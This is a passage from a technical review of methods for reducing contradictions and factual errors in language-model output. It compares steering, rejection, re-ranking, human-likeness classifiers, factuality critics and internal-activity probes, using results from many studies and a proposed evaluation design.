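Director was about as fast as the plain chatbot and nearly 40 times faster than FUDGE. Its accuracy is harder to assess, because another classifier scored the replies. Arora and colleagues report that this classifier labelled 93.6% of human-labelled test conversations correctly. If its error rate is the same for contradictory and consistent replies, a chatbot that never contradicted itself would also score about 94%, so the difference between the two versions of Director means little. The classifier was also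 trained on DECODE, as were all the methods it scored, so it may miss the same contradictions they do. Human evaluators compared Director with the plain chatbot only on toxic language. Detector and human judgments differed widely in Nie and colleagues' test, so people would probably find a smaller reduction in contradictions than the table shows.

Joint training changes the language model as well as adding a classifier, so the improvement could come from either, as with Baidu's Titan. Arora and colleagues separated the two effects by freezing the language model and training only the classifier head. This still reduced the repetition score to 34.27 and raised the share of replies judged free of contradiction to 91.4%, so most of the gain came from steering. In some experiments, joint training also slightly worsened the language-model head's perplexity, presumably because one network had to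 serve both tasks.

### What consistency implies for truth

When two statements about the world conflict, at least one is false, and both may be, as when one sentence dates the first ascent of Everest to 1935 and another to 1947. Removing the conflict makes the text more accurate only if it tends to remove a false statement.

Token-by-token steering has no such tendency, because it favours whatever the model wrote first. Suppose a model has written the wrong year, 1935, and is about to write the correct one, 1953, in a later sentence. A contradiction classifier lowers the probability of 1953, so the model may repeat 1935 and make two errors instead of one. Rejecting the whole text would avoid this but has a different weakness.

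Suppose a model states the year twice in each passage, and each statement is independently right with the probability shown in the table. The last two columns show the share of statements that are right when all contradictory passages and no others are rejected, and when the second statement is always steered to match the first.

| Each statement is right | The wrong statements | After rejection | After steering |
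|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | Always give the same wrong year | 84% | 70% |
| 30% of the time | Always give the same wrong year | 16% | 30% |
| 30% of the time | Are spread evenly over ten wrong years | 65% | 30% |

If each statement has a 70% chance of being right, both are right in 49% of passages and both give the same wrong year in 9%. Rejecting contradictory passages leaves only these, so accuracy rises to 84% (49 out of 58). If the chance is 30%, accuracy falls to 16% (9 out of 58), because more passages agree on the wrong year than on the right one. Rejection therefore improves accuracy for a model that is usually right or whose errors vary, and lowers it for one that usually gives the same wrong answer. Steering removes every contradiction without changing accuracy.

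Self-consistent errors, which a model repeats each time it is sampled, are common enough to matter. In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), Tan, Sun and colleagues sampled 15 answers to each question and counted an error as self-consistent if it appeared in all of them. Across nine Qwen and Llama models on a set of science questions, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. A detector that measures disagreement between samples recognised the varying errors well, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, but scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, where guessing would give 0.5.

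A different model can help detect self-consistent errors because it often makes different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made such an error, the larger Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. Tan and colleagues improved detection by also training a classifier on a second model's internal activity as it processed the answer.

Consistent models can be less reliable. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to complete tasks such as giving an example of a concept, and then to judge whether their output fitted the request. Models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more of a set of physician-confirmed medical mistakes, even after adjustment for their scores on medical exam questions. This is a correlation across only ten models, and the study found no such link across concepts within a single model. A model that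 tends to approve whatever it reads would also appear consistent.

### Repetition and contradiction in current models

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested 25 model configurations on 2,415 questions about images. They selected questions that tend to provoke faults, so the rates are higher than in ordinary use. Another language model judged the final answers. These are some of the results with the models' reasoning mode switched off:

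| Model | Repetition | Contradiction | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 38.9% | 26.9% | 74.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 16.7% | 0.5% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 16.8% | 0.4% | 32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.1% | 1.2% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 40.8% |

The large models rarely contradicted themselves but often gave wrong answers. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.5 contradicted itself in 0.14% of its answers and was wrong in 25.1%, so almost none of its wrong answers contained a detected contradiction. The true contradiction rates may differ somewhat, because the candidate judges Wang and colleagues tried were less reliable on contradiction than on repetition. One of them, Hy3, had an F1 of 82.4 out of 100 for repetition and 57.4 for contradiction, measured against human labels.

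Contradictions are easier to find when a model has to keep track of more statements. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, found that even DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini were not fully consistent when comparing points on a line or working out relationships in a family tree. In the long stories that Li and colleagues tested, most conflicts concerned the timeline or details such as names, quantities and people's appearance. A fictional story can be consistent without describing anything that happened.

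Faults occur more often in wrong answers. Wang and colleagues looked for repetition, self-contradiction, unfinished reasoning left in the answer, and explanations that did not support the answer. Among the longest sixth of responses without reasoning, they found at least one of these four faults in about 86% of wrong answers and 56% of correct ones. Discarding faulty responses would therefore raise the share of correct answers among the rest, but it would also discard more than half of the correct long answers.

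Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier on labelled faults and used it to penalise faulty answers during reinforcement learning. They compared this with training that rewarded only correct answers, using a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. Rewarding correctness alone raised accuracy on their test from 49.4% to 50.6%, but also raised repetition from 25.3% to 36.3%. With the penalty, repetition fell to 15.2%, contradiction rose from 9.9% to 10.9%, and accuracy was almost unchanged at 50.7%. Average accuracy on ten other benchmarks was 78.9% with the penalty and 79.6% without it. The penalty for contradiction was less than half that for repetition, which may partly explain why only repetition declined.

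## Whether a human-likeness score tracks factual accuracy

A filter that selects human-sounding text can make a model more accurate only if the model's true outputs score higher than its false ones. Available tests suggest that human-likeness scores closely track writing quality but are only weakly related to truth, if at all. Most of this evidence is indirect or comes from older models.

### True and false answers from the same model

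Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, came closest to a direct test. They had Grover, a news-writing model, generate both the true and the false text, so a detector could not identify the false text by its origin. For each example, they added a question to the end of a CNN article and took the first sentence Grover wrote as the answer. In one article, Argentina's president, Cristina Fernandez, called for dialogue and respect for the law. Asked who had made this appeal, Grover named Hilda Duhalde, one of her opponents.

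The researchers discarded the 29% of answers that made no sense and marked each remaining answer false if it contained a false statement. Removing the nonsense also removed much of the difference in fluency, which makes this a better test of truth than most. They also deleted from each article the sentence that best matched the question and answer, so the detector could not look the answer up.

Schuster and colleagues report "very low" performance, without giving figures, for Grover's original detector, which was trained only to tell human articles from generated ones. On its own, this is weak evidence about whether human-likeness tracks accuracy, because the same detector was right only 37% of the time about the origin of a single sentence added to a human article. They therefore retrained it for each task, using truth labels for some and origin labels for others.

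| Question for the retrained detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Did GPT-2 write the last sentence of this article? | 95% |
| Did a person or Grover write this answer? | 83% |
| Is Grover's answer true or false? | 71% |
| Has someone reversed two statements in this article? | 53% |
| Has someone reversed ten statements in this article? | 65% |

The fairest comparison is between 83% and 71%, since both figures are for short answers to questions about CNN articles. Part of the 71% came from answer length. Longer answers have more room for a false statement, and a classifier that used only length was right 56% of the time, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. On false answers of up to ten words, the detector's accuracy fell to 62%. The detector was trained on truth labels, so an origin classifier, trained without them, would probably do worse.

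For the last two tasks, the researchers deleted "not" or "no" from some statements in *New York Times* articles and added the same number of negations elsewhere. The edits left the style almost unchanged, and the detector did little better than chance when an article had only two edits. But some of the edited articles may not have been false. Among the altered articles that human readers had taken for real, the researchers found that the added negation had changed the meaning in only 60%.

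Two volunteers also judged about 100 of Grover's answers. The one who had only the article reached an F1 of 0.68, slightly below the detector's 0.71. The other could consult outside sources and reached 0.84. The comparison is rough, with only one person in each condition, but it suggests that better evidence would help more than better judgment of style. Schuster and colleagues point out that people often write differently when they lie, whereas a language model writes true and false sentences in the same way.

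### Studies of newer models

A brief search of research from 2025 and 2026 found no study that compares an origin classifier's scores for correct and hallucinated answers from the same model. The closest, *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), uses one method to detect both generated text and hallucinations. A network turns each text into a list of numbers, and the method measures how far a new text is from a set of reference texts, allowing for how widely those texts vary. The reference texts are human answers when the method is detecting generated text and correct statements when it is detecting hallucinations.

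For detecting generated text, the better of the two versions had an AUROC of 0.97 for GPT-5.4, 0.95 for GPT-5.4 mini and about 0.8 for three Gemini models. For detecting hallucinations, the AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.75 depending on the version and the data. The two problems used different texts, so the size of the gap means little. Zhang and colleagues fitted the method separately to each problem and did not test whether distance from human writing predicts falsehood. Their results do suggest that falsehood is harder to detect than generated text, even for a method that uses correct statements as its reference.

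*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) tested how well a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's probabilities separate right from wrong answers to science questions. The AUROC was 0.578, so right answers tended to be only slightly more probable. The formula for a classifier's log-odds subtracts the model's log probability, so this weak signal would lower the scores of right answers unless they were also more common in the corpus by at least as much.

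Classifiers can mistake machine-written text for false text even when they are trained on articles labelled true or false. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, trained ten detectors on genuine articles by people, fake articles by people and fake articles by ChatGPT. On the larger of their two data sets, the detectors recognised at least 98% of ChatGPT's fake articles but only 56% to 78% of those written by people. The researchers then had ChatGPT paraphrase genuine news, and the detectors did much worse on the paraphrases than on the human-written versions.

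The training examples contained no true articles by ChatGPT, so a fake-news detector could treat signs of machine writing as evidence of falsehood. Su and colleagues reduced this bias by adding paraphrased genuine news to the training examples. A classifier trained to distinguish human from machine writing relies on the same signs, and its training labels can't correct the bias because they don't record whether a text is true.

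### Reliable and unreliable news outlets

Developers also use classifiers to select training text. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained one to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web pages from a random sample of the web, and used it to favour pages that resembled the first group. Like a human-likeness score, this classifier's score measures resemblance to a preferred body of text, and developers use it in much the same hope that such text is more reliable. However, it doesn't separate human from machine writing, because people wrote most of the text in both groups.

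Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter from its published description, and their version told the two groups apart with 91.7% accuracy. They used it to score about 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual reliability and 7,700 from outlets rated low. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085), and many articles from unreliable outlets scored high.

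With a sample this large, the non-significant p-value of 0.085 implies that, for any threshold, the shares of reliable and unreliable articles scoring below it differed by no more than about two percentage points, so a filter using that threshold would have discarded almost the same proportion of each. The main weakness is that the ratings apply to whole outlets. Unreliable outlets also publish true stories, which would make a difference between true and false articles harder to detect.

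The filter responded strongly to subject matter. Gururangan and colleagues used it to score 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam and found a correlation of only 0.12 between its scores and the examiners' marks. The essay question mattered far more. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored much higher than essays on whether it is best to travel in a group. Among opinion pieces in school newspapers, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher on a 100-point scale than those about food.

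If an origin classifier also scores some subjects higher than others, the effect will differ among the three filtering procedures. Re-ranking and resampling compare continuations of the same prefix, which mostly share a subject, so the bias should matter less there. Rejection applies the same threshold to every request, so it could discard accurate answers about cooking and accept inaccurate ones about politics.

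### What "page quality" meant to the raters

Bahri, Metzler and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality*, provide the best evidence that detectors of generated text measure something useful. They applied two detectors trained on GPT-2's output to 500 million English web pages. Pages that the detectors scored as machine-written also tended to be low quality, even though neither detector was trained on quality ratings.

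Human ratings covered far fewer pages. For each detector, the researchers selected 105 long pages: 35 from the half per cent that looked least machine-written, 35 from the middle of the range and 35 from the half per cent that looked most machine-written. Two raters graded each page on this scale:

- 0: the text is incomprehensible or logically inconsistent.
- 1: the text is comprehensible but poorly written, with frequent errors of grammar.
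- 2: the text is comprehensible and reasonably well written, with few such errors.

The raters' grades correlated with one detector's at 0.74 and with the other's at 0.71. For a classifier trained to recognise spam emails, the correlations on the same pages were 0.45 and 0.50. Choosing pages from the two extremes probably raised all these figures, since it left out most of the hard-to-rank pages.

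None of the grades depends on whether a page is true. Bahri and colleagues name factual correctness as one part of page quality but set it aside to study language alone. False medical advice would earn a 2 if it were clear and grammatical. The lowest grade combines incomprehensible text with illogical text, so it is impossible to tell from the ratings whether the detectors responded to contradictions or only to garbled sentences.

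The pages with the worst scores included crude machine translations, advertisements for essay-writing services and text stuffed with search keywords. One page mixed phrases about weight-loss products into a story about a commander and his army. Filtering out such pages improves fluency and may also remove some false health claims, but only those on badly written pages.

Even the link between a human-likeness score and fluency depends on how the model samples its words. Ippolito and colleagues found that top-k sampling, which avoids the odd words that people notice, put up to 80% of its probability on the 500 most common tokens. In human writing, the same share covered at least 1,100 tokens. A classifier that counted words but ignored their order could therefore identify top-k text 79% of the time. If a developer pools outputs from several sampling rules, the smoother text could receive the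 lower credibility score.

### Falsehoods that people also write

Careful human writing contains factual errors too. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) examines corrections to newspaper articles, which contain few grammatical errors. The mistakes included wrong units and kanji misconversions (Japanese words written in the wrong characters). Such an article is still a positive example of human writing for an origin classifier.

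Common misconceptions are a problem for a human-likeness score because many people repeat them. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, call a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it is likely under the model's training distribution. They wrote 817 questions to provoke such answers, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The most truthful model they tested, a version of GPT-3, avoided false statements in 58% of its answers, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

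Larger models were generally less truthful on these questions. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. To check whether the form of the questions caused the errors, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these versions, which supports the idea that they had learned the misconceptions from people.

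The models in that study are now outdated, but the cause of their errors still matters for an origin classifier. If a model repeats a misconception about as often as people do, the misconception gives the classifier no basis for lowering a text's human-likeness score. If later training makes the model repeat it less often, the misconception will raise the score.

*TruthfulQA* also describes a classifier trained to predict truth rather than human-likeness. To score answers automatically, Lin and colleagues trained a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on answers labelled true or false. It agreed with human judgments on 90% to 96% of answers from models it had not seen. However, its training examples covered the same questions and included reference answers written by the researchers, so it may have learned which answers to these questions are right without learning how to judge answers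 to other questions.

### Fluent guesses

Fluency may have been a rough guide to accuracy when models often wrote badly, because a model that wrote incoherent sentences could also get the facts wrong. Leading models now rarely write badly, but they still guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In October and November 2026, the firm reported rates from 4% to 59% for leading models.

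These percentages are shares of the questions a model did not answer correctly. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest, it gives a wrong answer to about 18% of all questions. With a guessing rate of 4%, it would be wrong on about 1%. All of these models write fluently, so style is unlikely to explain such large differences in guessing. A filter for repetition and broken sentences would remove little from any model's output and would leave the guesses in place.

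An origin classifier might even favor guesses over admissions of ignorance. Chat models often admit ignorance in stock phrases that are probably much rarer in books and web pages than in the models' own output, so these replies would have a low density ratio. If one candidate reply admits ignorance and another confidently states a wrong date, re-ranking could choose the reply with the wrong date.

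### An experiment that would separate fluency from truth

A decisive test would compare texts that are equally fluent and check their claims one by one. For example, a developer could take 1,000 factual prompts and have the model write 16 candidate texts for each. The classifier's negative examples should come from the same model and sampling settings, so that a failure cannot be blamed on unfamiliar text. The test would then have four steps:

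1. Raters grade every candidate for fluency and self-contradiction without seeing its credibility score. The developer keeps only candidates that have the top grade and are similar in length, since length alone can help predict whether a text contains an error.
2. For each prompt, the developer selects the remaining candidate with the highest score and another at random. Comparing answers to the same prompt prevents the subject from influencing the result.
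3. Checkers divide both texts into individual claims and look each one up in outside sources, without knowing which text the classifier preferred.
4. The developer counts true claims, false claims and admissions of ignorance separately.

Checking a text drawn at random from all 16 candidates, including the badly written ones, would also help. The table gives invented averages for each text. The last three rows are alternative results for the same selection method.

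| How the developer selects the text | True claims | False claims | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all candidates | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| At random from fluent candidates | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| Highest score among fluent candidates, if the score reflects only fluency | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| Highest score among fluent candidates, if the score reflects truth | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Highest score among fluent candidates, if the score favours texts that claim little | 4 | 1 | 80% |

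If the developer compared the filter's choices only with random choices from all candidates, accuracy would be ten points higher even if the score reflected only fluency. Comparing fluent texts with each other removes this effect. Counting true claims then distinguishes between two kinds of score that produce the same accuracy. A score that reflects truth adds one true claim to the average text, while a score that favours short or vague texts removes three.

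If only accuracy is measured, a model can score higher by saying less. *TruthfulQA* counts "No comment" as a truthful answer. The best model tested was truthful in 58% of its answers, but only 21% were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the human's answers.

Even classifiers that learn from truth labels can discard correct material. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained classifiers to find invented names, dates and citations in a model's answers. Their best one reached an AUROC of 0.90 on long answers from Llama-3.3-70B. Because this is below 1, the classifier must have rated some genuine details as more likely to be invented than some that were, and a threshold strict enough to catch every invention would also flag some genuine details. A developer would have to test how much correct material an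 origin classifier discards. It would probably discard more, since it learns without truth labels.

Checking thousands of claims by hand would be slow, but a language model with web search could do much of it. Obeso and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label details, and its labels agreed with a person's on 84% of a sample of 50. When they planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the model found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

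The checker's mistakes make a filter's effect look smaller than it is. If a filter reduced the share of false claims by 5 percentage points, a checker with these error rates would measure a reduction of only 5 × (0.806 − 0.158), or about 3.2 points. This assumes that the checker is equally reliable on the filter's choices and the random ones, which people could verify on a sample.

The smaller the improvement the developer wants to detect, the more claims the test needs. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75%, at the usual 5% significance level, would require about 1,250 claims in each group with perfect checking and about 3,300 with the automated checker. Baidu's human evaluation of ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which did not isolate the filter, used only 30 factual questions. A thousand prompts with about ten claims per text would give about 10,000 claims in each group, leaving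 a margin because claims in the same text tend to be right or wrong together.

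## Training the classifier on false statements instead of generated text

A classifier that detects false statements must be trained on examples of them, and a model's ordinary output is a poor source because much of it is correct. Developers have instead altered a fact in each of many true sentences, or checked a model's answers and labelled them right or wrong. Classifiers trained on such examples detect many errors, but the evidence that they improve the text readers receive is much weaker.

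### Correct statements labelled as errors

In *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation*, Lango and Dušek (2023) illustrate how a true statement becomes a negative example. They had trained a language model to turn data records into sentences. One record lists the length of a ship, the A-Rosa Luna, as 125,800 millimetres and its power source as MTU Friedrichshafen. A person had described the engine before the length. The model wrote, "The A-Rosa Luna is 125.8m long and is powered by MTU Friedrichsburger".

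Only the last word of this output is wrong. But Lango and Dušek made a negative example of every prefix that included the first word that differed from the human description. "The A-Rosa Luna is 125.8m long" therefore became a negative example, although it is true and agrees with the record. A classifier trained on it learns to give a correct statement a lower score for putting the length first.

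In *Language Model Pre-training on True Negatives*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues measured a similar problem in models that learn by filling in hidden words. Standard training treats every word except the original as an error. In one passage, the hidden word was "primary", describing a function of an immune system, so the model's answer, "main", counted as wrong. Using a dictionary of synonyms, they found at least one such case in about 7% of passages. When they stopped penalising the synonyms, a small model's average score on a set of language tests rose from 80.4 to 81.4.

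That count covers only single words with a listed synonym. A generated paragraph can differ from the original in every sentence and still be correct, so the problem is much larger for an origin classifier. The problem also grows as models improve. If 95% of a model's statements are true, 95% of the statements in the classifier's negative examples are true.

### Changing one fact in a true sentence

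A developer can make a false statement on purpose by changing a detail in a true one. Suppose an article about mountaineering also mentions George Mallory, the year 1924 and K2's height of 8,611 metres. A program can then produce these negatives:

| Change | Sentence |
|---|---|
| None | Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the 8,849-metre summit of Everest in 1953. |
| Name | Edmund Hillary and George Mallory reached the 8,849-metre summit of Everest in 1953. |
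| Number | Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the 8,611-metre summit of Everest in 1953. |
| Date | Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the 8,849-metre summit of Everest in 1924. |

All four sentences are equally fluent, so a classifier cannot separate them by style. The replacements come from the same article, so it also cannot separate them by checking whether a name or number appears there.

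Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, trained a classifier called FactCC on sentences from news articles, some of which they made false by swapping names, numbers or pronouns, or by adding or removing "not". For true examples they used the original sentences and paraphrases made by translating a sentence into another language and back. This gave them about a million examples, half of them false.

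They also duplicated or deleted random words in the training examples of both classes. A broken sentence could then be either consistent or inconsistent with its article, which discouraged the classifier from relying on poor fluency. But some of the swaps left a different clue. One changed the name of the football coach Guy Luzon to produce "Charlton coach Bordeaux", which a classifier can reject without reading the article.

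To test FactCC, Kryściński and colleagues labelled 503 sentences from real summarisation systems, leaving out unreadable ones. FactCC reached a balanced accuracy of 74.2%. This measure averages the accuracy on consistent and inconsistent sentences, so guessing scores 50%. The same kind of network scored only 51.5% when trained on an existing human-labelled data set about whether one sentence follows from another, and 52.1% when trained on one about fact-checking. The human labels were probably more reliable than FactCC's automatic ones, but the examples were less like the errors that summarisers make.

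In one article, a publicist named Angela Moore said that the blues musician B.B. King was back home with his grandchildren. A summariser wrote that Moore was back home with "his grandchildren". A version of FactCC that also highlights the suspect words correctly rejected the sentence.

Most of FactCC's mistakes involved errors of common sense, which are easy for people to spot but hard to produce with a fixed set of swaps. It also judges each summary sentence separately, so it misses conflicts between sentences. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) adds that FactCC fails on summaries that reword their source heavily. Current models reword freely, so this weakness matters more now than in 2019.

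The labels show whether a statement agrees with the source article, not whether it is true, so a swap that happened to correct a misprint in the article would still produce a negative example.

### Re-ranking summaries by entailment

FactCC's test measured only detection. *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a classifier can choose a correct summary from several candidates. It used entailment models, which estimate the probability that one sentence follows from another. People had written and labelled these models' training examples, so the negative examples were neither generated text nor automatic swaps.

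The errors the researchers hoped to remove were mostly in fluent sentences. One summariser was given a text about a duchess who was about to give birth, which would make Prince George an older brother. Its summary stated that the prince "is due to give birth". The share of summaries with at least one error ranged from 8% to 26% across three systems. The system with the 8% rate stayed closest to the wording of its sources.

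Falke and colleagues scored a summary S with n sentences against a document D in this way:

score(S) = (1/n) × Σⱼ max_d N(d, sⱼ)

N(d, sⱼ) is the probability that summary sentence sⱼ follows from document sentence d. The formula takes the highest such probability for each summary sentence and averages the results. In a long summary, one false sentence can have little effect on the average. A summary with nine sentences at 0.99 and one false sentence at 0.10 averages 0.90, which is higher than the score of a fully correct summary whose ten sentences each score 0.88.

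The first test used five entailment models on 107 articles, each with five candidate summaries, including at least one correct and one incorrect. The summariser's own first choice was wrong for 42.1% of the articles. The most capable model, based on BERT, reduced this to 28.0%. It replaced a wrong summary with a correct one 25 times and did the reverse 10 times. Of the other four models, two improved the results slightly and two made them worse.

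On a separate test of 100 articles, Falke and colleagues re-ranked 100 candidates per article with a weaker model, ESIM, because the BERT model was unavailable. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. Re-ranking improved 11 summaries and made 14 worse, a difference that chance could easily explain, but there was no sign of a benefit. The larger pool of candidates may also have worsened the results, as in other best-of-n tests.

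The models seem to have relied on shared words. One article described a home "built for former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser" that had opened for inspection. A candidate summary read that the home "was built for inspection", and all five models gave this a probability of at least 96%. In a simpler test with one correct and one incorrect sentence, the best of the five models chose the incorrect one 32.4% of the time, compared with 16.1% for people. Kryściński and colleagues later ran FactCC on the same pairs, and it chose wrongly 30.0% of the time, so training on altered facts helped only a little on this task.

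### Which negatives work best

Lango and Dušek directly compared altered text with generated text as negative examples. They trained five classifiers, which they call critics, on different negative examples and used the same language model throughout. A critic estimates the probability that the text so far matches the data record, and it weights each token as Director's classifier does. For their main test, Lango and Dušek set the exponent, γ in Director's formula, to 0.25, so even a token with a 1% chance of matching the record keeps about a third of its original weight. The critic therefore changes the text mainly where the model has an alternative of similar probability. To save time, it scores only the five most probable tokens at each step.

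Annotators then examined outputs for 100 data records without knowing which system had written them. In the table, a major error is a fact that the record does not support. The match rate is calculated automatically over the whole test set using an entailment model.

| Negative examples | Match rate | Outputs with major errors | Outputs with poor fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 84.1% | 40% | 20% |
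| A random wrong word | 85.5% | 30% | 17% |
| A random sentence or word in place of the right one | 86.8% | 29% | 11% |
| A likely word from a model that had not seen the record | 85.9% | 29% | 19% |
| A likely word from the generator itself | 83.4% | 37% | 21% |
| The generator's own text after it departs from the human description | 83.9% | 37% | 18% |

The first three critics reduced major errors by 10 or 11 percentage points, while the last two, which are the closest to an origin classifier, had little effect. A likely explanation is that a generator with access to the record usually writes something correct, so many of its words are mislabelled when they are used as negative examples. A model without the record makes more errors, so fewer of its words are mislabelled.

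Random words and sentences also tend to read badly, so the critics trained on them could have improved the output partly by learning fluency. Better evidence comes from the critic trained with negatives from the model that had not seen the record. It reduced major errors by 11 points while poor fluency hardly changed, which suggests that a critic can improve source consistency without making the text more fluent. The fluency figures are not very reliable, though. When a second annotator repeated a small sample of the first's work, the two agreed on poor fluency barely more often than chance would predict, whereas their agreement on major errors was fairly good.

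The ranking of the three useful critics also changed with the data. On a set of dialogues, the critic trained on random wrong words raised the match rate from 74.8% to 79.6%, while the one trained on replaced sentences raised it only to 75.4%. The third, which had looked promising, lowered it to 71.3%, and both critics trained with negatives from the generator lowered it too. On the original data, with a stronger search for probable text, those two raised it slightly, from 85.2% to 86.6% and 86.1%, but the critic trained on replaced sentences raised it to 89.8%.

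### Factuality re-ranking in 2026

More recent re-rankers divide a summary into small claims and check each one against the source. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, combined such a check with a vote among the model's own summaries. For each article the model writes 16 candidates and another 64 summaries for comparison. A candidate's final score is

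0.75 × consensus + 0.25 × consistency

Consensus is the candidate's average agreement with the 64 other summaries, and consistency is its agreement with the article. The method puts both on a common scale before adding them. Consensus helps because an invented detail will seldom appear in many independent summaries, but it doesn't catch errors that the model repeats across them.

With three older summarisers and random sampling, the method raised the score on FIZZ, an automatic measure of consistency with the source, from 39.4 to 52.4 on one set of news articles. On a second set, which calls for one-sentence summaries in fresh wording, the score rose from 16.9 to 27.8. Llama 3, a more recent model, gained less, rising from 25.0 to 28.5 on the first set and from 22.1 to 24.4 on the second. Soetedjo and colleagues used a different measure, FENICE, for the re-ranking, but it works on similar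 principles to FIZZ.

The benefit was less clear when the older models instead searched for several probable summaries. FIZZ fell from 68.4 to 65.9 on the first set. On the second set, re-ranking lowered ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary, from 34.6 to 30.2. This drop may reflect worse summaries, but the human-written summaries in these collections are of doubtful quality, so less overlap with them does not necessarily mean a worse summary.

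Human raters saw little difference. Three of them judged summaries of 50 articles from the first set on a scale from 1 to 5. With re-ranking, the average rating rose from 4.79 to 4.87 for factuality and from 4.71 to 4.73 for fluency. Two other versions of the method scored slightly lower on factuality than the summaries without re-ranking. The rated summaries came from the search setting, where the automatic gains were weakest, and the original ratings left little room for improvement. Even so, the large gains on automatic measures are poor evidence that readers would see an equally large gain.

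### Asking the model to judge its own answer

All of these methods need a source document. When someone asks a chatbot a question without providing one, a filter needs another way to tell true statements from false ones, and the model's own knowledge is the easiest to use.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues explored two ways to use a model to predict whether an answer is correct. In the first, they gave the model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true, and measured the probability it assigned to "true". In the second, they had the model attempt many questions with known answers, then trained an added output to predict from the question whether the model would get it right. The labels in the second method record only correctness, so fluent wrong answers count the same as clumsy ones. Kalai and colleagues cite this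 work as evidence that both a model's replies and its internal activity carry information about whether it is right.

Models recognise some of their own mistakes. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) collected questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then defended it with a false claim. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models had made the claims to support answers they had already committed to, and a separate check avoids that commitment. These models are old, and the questions were chosen to provoke this behaviour, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary use today.

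In *Consistency Is the Key*, Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025) split the check into smaller questions. Suppose a model writes that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. Their program picks out the names and dates, writes a question about each, and asks the model. If the model now gives 2022 as the third date, the mismatch reveals the error. The program also flags a matching answer if the model gives the alternatives almost equal probability.

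The method was tested on two small models and four data sets, using the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect detector scores 1, and a random one scores the share of items that are false, so results on different data sets are not directly comparable. The method scored between 0.66 and 0.86. The strongest competing method, which samples several new answers and asks the model whether they support the original, scored between 0.54 and 0.92. It scored higher in four of the eight comparisons, lower in three and the same in one. Both methods miss errors that the model repeats consistently.

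### Probes for invented details

A classifier can also read a model's internal activity. Obeso and colleagues did this with the labels of invented names, dates and citations that Claude had produced by searching the web. Their simplest classifier, called a linear probe, computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

h is the list of numbers that represents a token near the model's final layer. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. A detail's score is the highest among its tokens, because in a phrase like "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong. A stronger version also trains small additions to the model's earlier layers.

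The table shows AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. Semantic entropy measures how much the model's answers vary in meaning when it answers again.

| Method | Long factual answers | Medical answers | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Stronger probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

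The probes had not been trained on the medical or mathematical questions. The result on mathematics is more surprising, because a wrong solution usually contains no invented name or date. The probes may have learned a broader sign of error than their labels describe.

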